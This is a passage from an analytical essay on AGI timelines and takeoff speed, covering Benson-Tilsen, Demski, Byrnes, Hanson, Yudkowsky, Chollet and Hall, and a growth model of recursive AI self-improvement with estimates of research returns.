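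Demski accepts the history but doubts that the choice of method matters so much in AI. He thinks genetic algorithms, which copy, vary and select candidate programs, do about as well as deep learning when they get similar ingenuity and computing power. If he is right, doing the work well matters more than finding a new method. But this is hard to check, because nobody has spent nearly as much on the alternatives as today's largest language models cost.

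### Originary ideas

Benson-Tilsen calls an idea "originary" when a person arrives at it for themselves instead of copying it, even if others already had it. A child forms the concept of a chair largely independently, by dealing with things that people sit on, and then attaches the word "chair" to it. He thinks language models mostly pick up concepts from text written by people who already had them. He treats the question of whether AGI is near as the question of whether AI systems can gain ideas the way the child does.

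Demski grants that models learned about chairs mostly by copying, but thinks they have a little of the other ability. He points to the connect-the-dots experiment, in which a model that had seen only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed Python function could sometimes write out its code. Benson-Tilsen replies that the model is attaching a label to mental elements it already has, which is the easier half of what the child does. Benson-Tilsen's reading seems right if the function is, for instance, "multiply by three and add two", because the model already knows how to multiply and add. It still has to infer which known operations fit the examples, but it doesn't need a new concept.

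One reader of the dialogue objected that Benson-Tilsen was asking more of AI than we ask of people. The reader argued that ideas that extend human knowledge are so rare that society might have to raise a billion people to get one who advances a particular field. AI only has to succeed once, so perhaps it mainly needs more attempts. Benson-Tilsen answered that nearly every child has the relevant ability, and that great discoveries are rare because earlier people have already found the easy ones. More attempts help if each has some chance of success. A laptop that ran a random program every five minutes would also eventually produce an AGI, but that fact doesn't help us predict when.

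### What the training signal can reach

A model might still learn the child's ability from text if the text contained enough traces of it. Benson-Tilsen doubts that it does, and regards this question as a central point of disagreement. A few mathematicians, including George Pólya and Jacques Hadamard, wrote about how they thought, but most publish a cleaned-up result, without the false starts, the half-formed combinations they dropped, and the small instincts that made them stop. They couldn't write most of this down even if they tried, because introspection doesn't reveal it. The finished papers used to train a model therefore contain the leaps without the process that produced them.

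Demski agrees that nobody could reconstruct a mind in detail from its owner's writing, but he suspects that models can still learn the important parts, and he calls this a likely crux. The easier a habit of thought is for a network to represent, the less evidence of it the data might need to contain. Reinforcement learning also lets models learn from their own failed attempts, which provide false starts that no mathematician had to write down.

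Benson-Tilsen contrasts AI training with evolution, which selected on the results of whole lives. A genetic change that slightly alters how a brain learns might, over twenty years, produce a more capable adult. Natural selection can favour such a change whether it affects thoughts that take half a second, five minutes or five years. AI training mostly selects for performance on single tasks that are short by comparison, and developers add to this bias by testing their ideas in small training runs, where only some problems show up. He expects this to produce what he calls "Lazy Orchardists", systems that mostly pick the low-hanging fruit.

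Demski agrees with all of this, and Benson-Tilsen grants that quick feedback has great advantages and expects people to reach AGI about a million times faster than evolution did. Evolution's feedback was also very crude. It reduced everything an animal did to the number of descendants it left, whereas a language model gets a correction for every word it predicts. Noosphere89, a commenter on the dialogue, adds that people learn most of their abilities during their own lives, so researchers needn't repeat evolution's search. This objection is weaker than it looks, because evolution found the algorithms people learn with.

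By 2026, models could complete much longer tasks than before. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of the year models will succeed half the time at some software tasks that would take a person years or even decades. It also puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from around 15%. If the prediction about software is even roughly right, task length is no longer the obstacle that Benson-Tilsen's argument suggests. But the prediction applies to tasks that don't need much novel thinking and whose results are cheap and easy to check, which are the conditions Benson-Tilsen says training favours.

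Two other pieces support this view. *what the hell happened with agi timelines in 2026* lists the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* observes that developers are paying for training environments to teach models to use a web browser or Excel. This would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do. But it is only weak evidence, because a company that expected a better learner within a few years might still pay for such training to earn money in the meantime.

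### "We just need X"

When someone names an ability that AI lacks, someone else is likely to say that AGI needs only that. Benson-Tilsen has heard this about memory, learning over long periods, networks that modify their own weights, and several other things. His main objection is that seeing no reason for a design to fail isn't enough to show that it will work. A bridge's designer needs a positive account of how it will carry weight, and Benson-Tilsen thinks nobody has a comparable account for AGI.

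*Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* uses self-play as an example. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, which gave it endless practice against an opponent that improved as it did. The competition among evolving animals, like the play of children, contains much more structure than a game against a copy of oneself, so evolution's success doesn't show how far this kind of self-play can go or that it removes the limits of human data. Researchers have one useful kind of self-play, but it doesn't follow that they have, or will soon have, the kind that matters.

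Some things work without anyone understanding them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, pointed out that farmers bred better animals for centuries while knowing almost nothing about heredity. Benson-Tilsen answers that breeders started with animals that evolution had already refined, so they had good material to select from. He would expect AGI substantially sooner if researchers were varying and recombining detailed copies of human brains. A defender of language models could reply that human text is refined material too, which brings back the question of how much of thinking the text contains.

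He gives a similar answer to people who conclude from Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that only computing power matters. Sutton observed that general methods using lots of computing power have beaten systems built on human knowledge of a subject, but somebody still had to invent the general methods.

Benson-Tilsen sometimes raises this objection too quickly. Noosphere89 argued at length that models fall short because their weights stop changing after training and they have no long-term memory, so they keep losing the small insights from which people build large ones. Benson-Tilsen dismissed this as more of the same reasoning and said it contained no argument. Another commenter protested that it did contain one, even if a bad one. That seems fair, since Noosphere89 describes a mechanism and uses it to explain particular failures, such as getting stuck in loops. But Noosphere89 gives no reason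 to think that nothing else is missing.

### Whack-a-mole

Mateusz Bagiński, who attended the live discussion before the dialogue, turned the same suspicion into a general argument. In debates about AI safety, an optimist often answers each danger the pessimist names, but should still expect trouble from one that nobody has thought of. Bagiński said that Demski was likewise answering each named weakness of language models, and that however good the fixes sounded, there would be further weaknesses that no one had named.

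Demski answered that playing whack-a-mole with problems is more dangerous in safety, where the first one you miss may kill you. In capability research, "when you fail, you can try again", so researchers can keep fixing problems one at a time without a general theory. They don't need to fix them all, either. Once models are good enough at research to take over this work, it will go faster.

Bagiński replied that the number of attempts might be unlimited but the time wasn't. Demski had started from a 60% chance by 2030, and at the pace he observed, one big change in training every two years, that left time for only two or three more. Bagiński also suspected that the problems have a common source, which remains when researchers fix them one at a time. Demski thought that fixing individual problems was a reasonable way to find their source, and that whoever is fixing them becomes more capable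 with each fix. Demski's answer therefore depends on AI speeding up the research considerably.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen accepts that AI can speed up what the companies are doing, but doubts that they are working on the right thing. "If you work on not-the-thing 3x faster, so what?" he asks. He says most people never have the kind of idea he thinks is missing, a lucky few have one, and it usually takes deep knowledge and a long struggle. As far as he knows, OpenAI and its competitors aren't looking for such ideas.

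Demski asks why past progress in AI should tell us so little about future progress. He imagines Benson-Tilsen replying that advances in linguistics are no reason to expect solutions to old problems in physics. Demski answers that success would become much more plausible if linguists became excited about physics and tried hard to solve its problems. The leading AI companies are trying hard to build something smarter than people, but effort alone isn't enough. Alchemists tried for centuries to make gold and failed because they lacked nuclear physics.

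### Moving goalposts

Demski worries that Benson-Tilsen's idea of creativity works like a "god of the gaps", because it is easy to keep redefining "creative" as whatever AI can't yet do, and almost any success can look obvious afterwards. He admits that a definition can also be too generous, so that a calculator would count as creative for multiplying two numbers that nobody had multiplied before.

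Benson-Tilsen immediately replied that Demski had probably misunderstood the connect-the-dots experiment. A better defence is the list he had already posted in the comments under his 2023 essay of things models probably wouldn't do in the next few years, including inventing mathematical concepts that mathematicians find interesting. But he dislikes being pressed for such tests. He thinks people are right to rely on judgements they couldn't turn into a precise bet, such as whether a defendant acted intentionally.

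In a later exchange, apparently from early 2026, a reader asked whether he had changed his mind now that AI systems had solved some of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. "Very little / hard to evaluate", he answered, adding that he hadn't examined the results. He said that proving something new is a much broader category than inventing a concept that mathematicians go on to use. This matches his earlier list, so he hadn't changed his criteria in this case.

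But he also said that even inventing interesting concepts might turn out to be too loose a category, and that a model might do it without getting much closer to general intelligence. He has already given himself a reason to discount such concepts if models start producing them, so Demski's charge is fair on this point.

### Benson-Tilsen's probabilities

In 2023, he gave AGI a 3% to 10% chance of arriving within about 10 to 15 years and a further 40% to 45% chance over the next 45 years, with a median of around 2075. He called these "butt-numbers" and said he had almost no idea how much more understanding AGI would require. He would have given the early period a lower probability, but he left some room for his whole picture being wrong. In a later comment on the essay, he wrote that he still held basically all of it.

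By July 2025 he put the chance that the companies' current work would lead to AGI by 2030 below 4%, and he clarified in the comments that his own overall figure was the 1% or 0.5% already mentioned. His 2023 range, spread evenly over the years, would give about 1% to 5.5% for the same period, so he seems not to have shortened his timeline over those two years, when many others shortened theirs. He also thinks even a 0.1% chance of killing everyone would be an atrocious risk to take, and he wants all AGI research to stop.

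In November 2025 he debated Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates (2025), on whether AGI is decades away. He doesn't appear to have published new probabilities in 2026, and his answer about the Erdős problems suggests that his estimates had changed little, if at all, by then.

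## The view that a new learning algorithm would bring a fast takeoff

Steven Byrnes agrees with Benson-Tilsen that present methods lack something essential, but he expects a very fast takeoff once somebody finds it. He is a physicist by training who studies AI safety and the brain's algorithms as a research fellow at Astera, a non-profit organisation. In *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay from June 2025, he argues that language models will never become superintelligent, meaning far better and faster than people at working things out in nearly every field. He expects a different kind of AI, with a learning algorithm closer to the brain's, to go from unimpressive to superintelligent within about two years, and perhaps within a single training run. ("Foom" is slang for a leap of this kind.)

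### Two meanings of general intelligence

Byrnes uses "general intelligence" to mean the ability to work out how to do unfamiliar things, rather than knowledge of how to do many things. A language model that can draft contracts in forty languages already has more of that knowledge than any person, but a curious ten-year-old may be better at working out how to do something new.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay doubted that it matters whether an AI system picks up a new job as a person would or has to prepare for it first, provided that the preparation is quick and cheap, since people also have to go to school. Byrnes answered with the example of running a restaurant. He said that people who expect language models to become AGI would collect emails and files from successful owners, or build a simulated restaurant for the model to practise in. Human owners do neither, and instead start with an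 ordinary brain and learn as they go. He accepts that the difference would hardly matter if such preparation were always quick and cheap, but points out that the necessary data may not exist, especially when nobody has done the work before, as with finding a new idea about intelligence.

He thinks language models have learned a vast web of concepts from their training data and are very good at combining them. In an older comment, he acknowledged that they can also, to a small extent, invent concepts and fix inconsistencies, but not reliably enough to keep building on the results.

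In a thought experiment in the comments on *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (March 2026), developers train a model on text with all traces of linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, removed, and then let it read several textbooks on the subject. Byrnes predicts that it couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond those books. For each word fragment it writes, the model passes everything it has read through a fixed number of layers. Later concepts in linear algebra depend on earlier ones, so he thinks a model with none of them in its weights would run out of layers before it understood the later ones. It would face the same problem at the next fragment, because its weights wouldn't have changed. A student's brain changes as she studies, so by the fifth week she may understand a sentence that meant nothing to her in the first.

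A commenter objected that the model can get around the limit on layers by writing down what it has understood so far and building on it. Byrnes answered that such notes are just one more textbook. The commenter is right that the limit isn't absolute, since reasoning models routinely carry results through thousands of steps in writing. But this doesn't show that notes can replace learned understanding of a whole subject, and Byrnes says nobody has run the experiment. The commenter also suggested that automating AI research may not require anything as deep as a new linear algebra, because the field already has well-developed concepts and many easy improvements left. If so, existing concepts could be enough to start self-improvement even if Byrnes is right about the textbooks.

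Byrnes thinks LLMs still rely mostly on imitation, even with reinforcement learning. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), he points out that imitation gives a model something to learn from every word, while an automatic check of a long attempt may give it only a pass or a fail. He estimates that reinforcement learning could use half the computing power in training and supply only 0.01% of the information. A reader objected that a little information can matter a lot if it improves how the model reasons. This is a good objection, because a short instruction such as "check each step" can help a model more than a thousand facts.

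In the same discussion, Byrnes repeats his opinion that language models don't have a certain human ability to figure things out, "not now and not ever". He says he finds it hard to turn this into predictions. He is confident that language models couldn't wipe out humanity, invent technology centuries ahead of ours and colonise the galaxy, but that prediction is so extreme that we can check little of it in the meantime.

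### The simple core

Byrnes thinks intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has discovered yet. His main evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons, and he regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts out random. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in a fairly small genome, and evolution had little time to change them after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this same brain design went on to invent farming, science and rockets.

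This is good evidence that a compact algorithm can produce general intelligence. It is weaker evidence of how soon anyone will find one, because even a simple algorithm can be very hard to find. Byrnes uses this argument himself when critics ask why nobody has found the core of intelligence already, with so much money at stake. He compares it to the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that remains unsolved despite a million-dollar prize, even though the proof may turn out to be elegant.

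Byrnes also guesses that the new algorithm could reach human level, starting from nothing, on about one gaming graphics card. He puts the computing power needed at a thousandth of what developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a thousandth is 2 × 10²². One commenter estimated that a human brain does about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and that this much computing cost roughly $200,000 in 2025. At that price, Byrnes's training run would cost about $13,000. If he is right, tens of thousands of people could build a superintelligence once they knew the method, but the essay doesn't defend the guess about computing power.

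### Why little research might be left

Byrnes expects superintelligence to take 0 to 30 person-years of research after the new kind of AI first does something impressive that language models can't. By his estimate, *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, involves millions of person-years. The 0 to 30 person-years exclude the work needed to reach the starting point, which could take decades. The starting point also moves further away as language models improve, because the new method has to do more to stand out.

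Byrnes expects so little work after that point because the new method wouldn't get its abilities by imitating people. Imitation makes a language model useful quickly, but gives it no obvious way to go far beyond what people know. A brain-like system would have to develop its abilities for itself, much as deaf children in Nicaragua created a new sign language with its own grammar when they had none to copy. He argues that anything that could stop such a system short of superintelligence would also stop it from doing impressive work. Once it reached human level, developers could run it faster, make it larger, copy it and combine what the copies learned.

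The philosopher Nick Bostrom's formula from 2014 helps to explain why this doesn't require recursive self-improvement:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the effort spent improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose the remaining work takes two million person-years. A thousand researchers would need 2,000 years, so a takeoff within months is possible only if AI systems do nearly all of the work. If it takes 20 person-years, ten people can finish it in two years without help from AI.

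Byrnes agrees that the new systems would eventually do excellent AI research and could speed up the final stage. But he thinks an AI that good at research would already be just as good at everything else, so the critical part would be over. In his scenario, progress is therefore fast from the beginning, and recursive self-improvement adds to it only near the end.

This view also leaves one way for existing concepts to be enough. Language models might find the new algorithm themselves, for example by combining results from neuroscience and machine learning. Byrnes doubts they will, and expects them to help much as search engines and programming libraries do. He also isn't sure he would care if they did, because he is worried about what happens after the discovery.

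In June 2025 he estimated that the new kind of AI was "probably 5 to 25 years" away (2030 to 2050). He thinks it could come fairly soon because deep learning was a backwater as recently as 2012, but he won't rule out more than 25 years. He added a note to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026 but didn't change the range.

### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Google DeepMind announced in 2017, shows how fast a system can improve without redesigning itself. It began with the rules of Go and random play. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search procedure used its suggestions to look several moves ahead. The search usually found better moves than the network did alone. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's choices more closely and to predict the winner more accurately, which improved the next search.

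Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research who commented at length on Byrnes's essay, took figures from a graph in the AlphaGo Zero paper. After 15 hours of training, one version was rated about 2,400, roughly the level of the thousandth-best human player. After 40 hours it was rated about 4,000, somewhat above the best human. On the Elo scale used for these ratings, a player rated 1,600 points below an opponent should win about one game in 10,000.

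Each improvement produced better games to learn from, so the process was recursive in a weak sense. But only the network's weights changed, while the learning method and the search stayed as the engineers had written them. Byrnes uses the system's successor, AlphaZero, as his model of a brain-like system, which he expects would take a lot of work to match a skilled person and very little more to go far beyond one.

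Go is unusually well suited to this. Its rules are exact, so a program can work out what position follows from any move. Every finished game has a definite winner, so nobody has to judge whether the play was good. A program can play millions of games at almost no cost and learn from every loss. Scientists, by contrast, don't know all the rules of what they study, their experiments take time and money, and they may argue for years about whether an idea is any good. A commenter on Byrnes's 2026 post raised a similar objection and expected much slower takeoffs elsewhere. Byrnes replied that the post made a narrower point, about how much knowledge reinforcement learning can build. His reply is fair, but the objection still weakens the analogy in his earlier essay.

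Greenblatt adds that programs took many years to pass through the human range in chess and Go, although a single training run later did it in a day. He estimates that AlphaZero's method would need 30 to 300 times more computing power to go from 2 standard deviations above the median, the level of a skilled player, to 7.5, far beyond any human. For AI systems in general, he expects ten times more computing power to improve them by only about 1.2 standard deviations once they match top experts. At that rate, the same improvement from 2 to 7.5 would take nearly 40,000 times more computing power.

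### Is the cortex so different from a transformer?

Another commenter thinks the essay depends on its claim about the cortex, and finds that claim unconvincing. They cite Beren Millidge, a neuroscientist and AI researcher who believes machine learning researchers have already discovered many of the cortex's secrets. They also note that several other network designs perform about as well as the transformer but not much better, which suggests that most gains come from scale. In their view, people keep looking for a simple core because they don't recognise that they already have one in transformers, gradient descent and a lot of data.

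A reader who has modelled the basal ganglia (structures deep in the brain that help select actions) thinks the cortex does roughly what a transformer does, and expects AGI to be a language model with some missing parts added. Byrnes told someone else that he believes the opposite. He thinks the cortex is the important part, and that developers already know about the other parts and use them where they help.

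Byrnes says that nobody knows how the cortex works, which makes it hard to be confident that it works differently from a transformer. Better evidence for his view is that people learn from far less text and keep learning all their lives. But a transformer with better memory and training might also narrow that gap.

### Would imitation smooth the takeoff?

Greenblatt's main objection would apply even if Byrnes were right about the cortex. He expects a weaker and less efficient version of the new method to come first, running on huge data centres and perhaps combined with language models. Developers would add imitation wherever it helped, so the new systems would become useful earlier and improve more gradually. He gives about a 3% chance that a small team with little computing power goes from unimpressive AI to superintelligence in under two weeks. Their disagreement is smaller than this figure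 suggests, because Byrnes allows for a takeoff of up to two years and Greenblatt expects one of six months to a few years.

Byrnes doubts that imitation would help. When a clever person hears a remark they don't understand, they ask what it means rather than repeat it, and he thinks a reflex to repeat it would get in the way of learning. Greenblatt answered that developers could benefit from adding imitation even if the brain doesn't use it. Greenblatt seems right that developers would try it, because they already have the data and want results early.

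Another commenter argued that evolution improves things in small steps, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many parts that were each useful when they appeared. If there are 20 parts, researchers might build a modest AGI with the first few and need years to find the rest. Someone else replied that steam engines also developed in small steps, but someone copying a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. The reply shows only that a sudden jump is possible.

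In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026), Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm have made training language models less than 10 times more efficient since the transformer arrived. But a common estimate is that the computing power needed halves every eight months, which implies a roughly 4,000-fold gain over eight years. He attributes much of the other progress to better data and to fitting the software to the hardware, and concludes that researchers soon get close to the best that a method can do. He expects this to happen even sooner with the new method, because it would need neither the data nor the huge computers.

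He doesn't consider this strong evidence, and it depends on where we start counting. He leaves the switch to transformers out of his total, although he says it made a huge difference. If the first useful brain-like system resembles the networks that came before the transformer, its developers could still have a big discovery to make.

### Do language models already learn on their own?

Byrnes once said that a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, and he thought language models had no comparable way to keep improving. A commenter replied that models could easily be set up to keep improving by practising theorem proving, though much more slowly than people do, and that developers hadn't bothered because human text was cheaper. Another explained that a system can learn from its own work whenever good answers are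 easier to recognise than to produce. The success of training with verifiable rewards in mathematics and programming supports both commenters, but it doesn't show that the improvement can continue indefinitely.

In 2026 a reader pointed to a new system that improves at mathematics with the help of Lean, a program that checks proofs. Byrnes answered that people did mathematics long before they had proof checkers. He maintains that a closed group of language models can't develop useful new concepts and incorporate them into its own weights. Another reader mentioned Doc-to-LoRA, a Sakana AI method in which a second network turns a document directly into a small change to a model's weights. Byrnes liked the idea but didn't count it as real continual learning.

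Continual learning usually means adding knowledge and skills without losing old ones, and some developers expect to achieve it without a new kind of AI. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei thinks the problem may be easier than it looks, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, still call it "a fundamental challenge" and propose training a model on its own outputs to meet it. Such a solution would remove one of the clearest differences between language models and people, but it wouldn't refute Byrnes unless the models also used it to develop concepts that nobody had taught them.

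## The view that the loop would slow down

Someone can accept that existing concepts are enough to start AI improving itself, or that Byrnes's missing algorithm will be found soon, and still expect the improvement to be slow or to level off. The arguments for this view come mostly from the history of invention and from economists, who have spent decades measuring how research effort turns into progress.

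### Hanson on small insights

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this on their shared blog in 2008 and in front of an audience in 2011. Their exchange fills most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson saw a less than 1% chance that a single AI, programmed by hand, would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky put the chance above 10%.

Hanson imagines a company called UberTool that is seeking investors. It has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another, and it plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. The nearest real case Hanson could find was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would help people build better ones. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing.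 But his team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubts that a few more key insights would have made much difference. He thinks making a useful tool also takes thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use such tools.

He expects the same of minds. A single AI could get far ahead of everyone else only if there were large, undiscovered insights into how to build a mind, each making the next much easier to find. Hanson thinks such insights are rare. AI Impacts, which collects research on the future of AI, records his observation that academic progress, measured by citations, isn't "lumpy" in any field, meaning that it doesn't come mainly in a few large chunks. He also says that older AI researchers see nearly every new architecture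 as a rearrangement of earlier ones. People who think existing concepts are enough could cite this, since it means the field has got this far mostly by recombination. But Hanson credits AI's successes mostly to cheaper hardware and the combination of many small contributions, and only a little to new architectures.

Hanson thinks the world economy as a whole could still grow very fast. In 2008 he wrote that its doubling time could fall from about 15 years to between a week and a month, and Cunningham includes the passage in his survey of definitions. Hanson thinks the most likely cause is software copies of human brains, and he expects many firms and countries to share in the growth. His case is therefore strongest against the idea that one system would outgrow everyone else, but it is compatible with a very fast feedback loop spread across an economy.

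Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. Suppose a team's tools account for 5% of its performance. Making them 50% better improves the team by only 2.5%, which may not be enough to find the next improvement. If the tools accounted for half, the gain would be 25%. Engelbart could make it easier to copy and paste a sentence, but he couldn't improve the part of the brain that comes up with a good one. An AI that could rewrite itself might improve its own equivalent of that part.

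Yudkowsky has a similar complaint about economic models of growth. In all the data behind them, people with ordinary brains did the research. He asks whether the previous fifty years would have gone the same way if the researchers had been running on each year's newest computer chips. Hanson answers that every model leaves something out, and that he would rather rely on ideas that a large community of researchers has tested than on a new theory. He adds that the economy already contains many loops of mutual improvement, and they haven't made growth accelerate. He counts only three sudden, lasting increases in the growth rate in the last few million years, which came with the arrival of humans, farming and industry.

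The reply explains Engelbart's failure well, but the two men still disagree about how much of the progress in AI comes from thinking. If most of it does, better thinking can lead to still better thinking. If most of it comes from hardware, experiments and slowly accumulated know-how, an AI that improves its own thinking is in much the same position as Engelbart.

### Chollet on science

In his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet argues that intelligence is always fitted to a particular body, environment and culture, so a better brain alone wouldn't get very far. He also treats science as an existing self-improving system, since scientists produce the instruments and methods that later scientists use. The number of scientists has grown exponentially, but in his judgement progress has been roughly linear, because each field uses up its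 easier discoveries and becomes harder to coordinate as it grows.

Yudkowsky published a reply the same year. He pointed out that people do far better than chimpanzees in a huge range of environments, including many where neither evolved, so some brains do have a general advantage. A chimpanzee surrounded by books and laboratories doesn't become a scientist. Science has not changed scientists' brains, so it lacks what Yudkowsky regards as the strongest part of the loop.

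He had already argued against steeply diminishing returns in his exchange with Hanson. He said that natural selection put roughly constant pressure on our ancestors, and that successive improvements in their brains don't seem to have taken exponentially longer. Hanson doubted that anyone knows this. Evolution might have become better at searching as it built up a library of reusable parts, which would have hidden the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

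Whether progress looks linear, as Chollet says it does, depends on the units. If we count every doubling of computing speed as one step, a steady exponential looks like a straight line. But his claim that discoveries become harder is well supported. Yudkowsky's reply accepts this and adds an opposing effect, which is that an AI that improves its own mind brings more ability to the harder problems. Whether the loop speeds up depends on which effect is stronger.

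### A growth model

The economist Charles Jones published a model in 1995 that keeps these two forces separate, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adapt it to AI. In its simplest form,

d*A*/d*t* = *θ* · *L*^*λ* · *A*^(1−*β*).

Here *A* is software capability, *L* is research labour, and *θ* is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent *λ* determines how much extra researchers speed up progress. When *λ* = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress, but when *λ* = 0.5 it raises the pace by only 41%, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent *β* describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. If *β* = 0, a fixed number of researchers can keep software capability growing at a constant percentage rate. If *β* = 1, they add the same amount each year, so the percentage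 growth rate falls.

Now suppose that AI supplies the labour, so that *L* grows in proportion to *A*. After absorbing the constant of proportionality into *θ*, we get

d*A*/d*t* = *θ* · *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*).

Dividing by *A* gives a percentage growth rate of *θ* · *A*^(*λ*−*β*). This rate rises as software improves if *λ* is larger than *β*, and falls if *λ* is smaller. Economists usually write this condition using the returns to research, *r* = *λ*/*β*, the number of times software capability doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Growth accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below.

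Each doubling takes 2^(*β*−*λ*) times as long as the one before. With *β* = 1 and a first doubling of six months, small differences in *λ* add up:

| *λ* (here equal to *r*) | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 21 months | 121 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more capable. At *λ* = 1.2 doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 46 months, which no real system could achieve. At *λ* = 0.8 growth keeps slowing but never stops, and a thousandfold gain in ten years would still be enormous. So an *r* below 1 rules out a runaway loop in this model but still allows very large changes.

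The ratio *r* alone doesn't determine the speed. The table uses a *λ* above 1 only to keep *β* at 1. Such a value is unusual, since doubling the number of researchers rarely more than doubles their output. With *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.5, *r* is again 1.2, but ten doublings take 45 months instead of 35.

### Adding a ceiling

The model so far assumes that there is always something left to discover. To represent a limit *K* on what existing ideas allow, we can multiply the growth equation by (1 − *A*/*K*):

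d*A*/d*t* = *θ* · *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*) · (1 − *A*/*K*).

This example keeps *λ* = 1.2, *β* = 1 and the same *θ*, and sets the ceiling at 16 times the starting level. Growth accelerates for the first nine months, until software reaches a sixth of the ceiling, and then begins to slow. Software reaches half of the ceiling after 20 months and 95% of it after 37. This loop is recursive and fast but bounded. A laboratory that watched it for the first nine months would see no sign in the growth rate that it was about to level off.

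The dispute over human concepts is largely about *K*. Someone who thinks existing concepts are enough must believe either that *K* is very far above the present level or that the system will find new ideas that raise *K* before it reaches that limit. Measurements of *r* can't settle this, because they come from research done while there was still room to improve.

Some limits to improvement in AI are already visible. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip. If a kernel is 50% efficient, perfecting it can only double its speed. They also expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows because of whatever AI can't improve, as in Benson-Tilsen's arithmetic about speeding up only part of a job.

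### Hall on unlimited improvement

A mind that could always learn whatever it needed next might have no ceiling. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, calls this ability "universality" and distinguishes it from speed. He estimates that ten years of hardware progress would let a human-level AI read a book in a second and take a college course in ten minutes. But the faster AI might still never grasp an idea the slower version couldn't.

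Most experience up to 2007 counted against universality. Every animal that learns seems to reach a limit, and chimpanzees will never build a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they try. For half a century, programs meant to improve themselves had "run out of steam". Theory also gives a reason for doubt, because a learner needs strong assumptions about what it is likely to find if it is to learn much from little evidence. Statisticians call such assumptions inductive bias, and strong ones restrict what the learner can learn.

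On the other side, Hall points to evolution. Each new structure increases the number of possible next designs, so a simple search should have stalled at single-celled life. It didn't, which suggests there is some way to keep the search manageable. Hall thinks science is an even better argument. An individual forgets, grows old and dies, but there is no visible upper limit to what the scientific community can learn, even about things as foreign to our instincts as planets moving through empty space. If people can build a machine as intelligent as a person, they can also build a community of such machines. Hall concludes that universality is possible.

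Hall therefore partly agrees with Good's argument. A single mind of average ability may fall just short of universality, and Hall suggests that universality may require the ability of a research scientist, with an IQ of around 140. Unlimited feedback would then not begin until there was a whole community of AI scientists, so he expects a slower takeoff than other writers feared. He also predicted that the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". That prediction now looks wrong, since programming turned out to be one of the things language models do best.

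Hall's argument from science is weaker when the scientists are copies of one system. He says a person can become so set in his ways that he stops learning, and that science avoids this because some maverick has a different bias that happens to fit the facts. A thousand copies of one model may all have the same bias. And a community with no limit on what it can learn can still learn slowly, as the centuries between Newton and the computer show.

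### Estimates of *r*

When progress is steady, *r* equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues get a rough value for AI by starting from an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year, which means efficiency triples. Research effort has grown at about the same rate, since staff numbers and the supply of chips have also roughly tripled each year. That makes *r* about 1, which is the border between acceleration and slowdown.

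Other estimates of efficiency give very different values of *r*. If research effort has tripled each year, *r* is about 0.4 for improvements measured in small training runs, where efficiency rose 1.5-fold a year, and about 0.8 for those measured in large runs, where it rose 2.5-fold. For all the methods used to build a model, including those applied after pretraining, one estimate is 3.5-fold a year, which gives an *r* of 1.1, and another is tenfold, which gives 2.1. Davidson and Houlden's 2025 model of a software-driven explosion used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Estimates for other kinds of software don't narrow the range much. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024) estimated about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, which has unusually good records.

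The estimates also rely on poor data. Company headcounts include many people who aren't researchers, and few reliable figures exist for the computing power used to train models since 2024. The formula also assumes steady progress, but progress wouldn't be steady if the loop took off. The estimates therefore show only that *r* may be above or below 1.

### Experiments and computing power

The growth model makes a runaway loop less likely once it includes experiments, which need chips as well as time. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If AI multiplied the number of researchers by a thousand but the number of chips stayed the same, most of the new researchers might spend their time waiting for chips.

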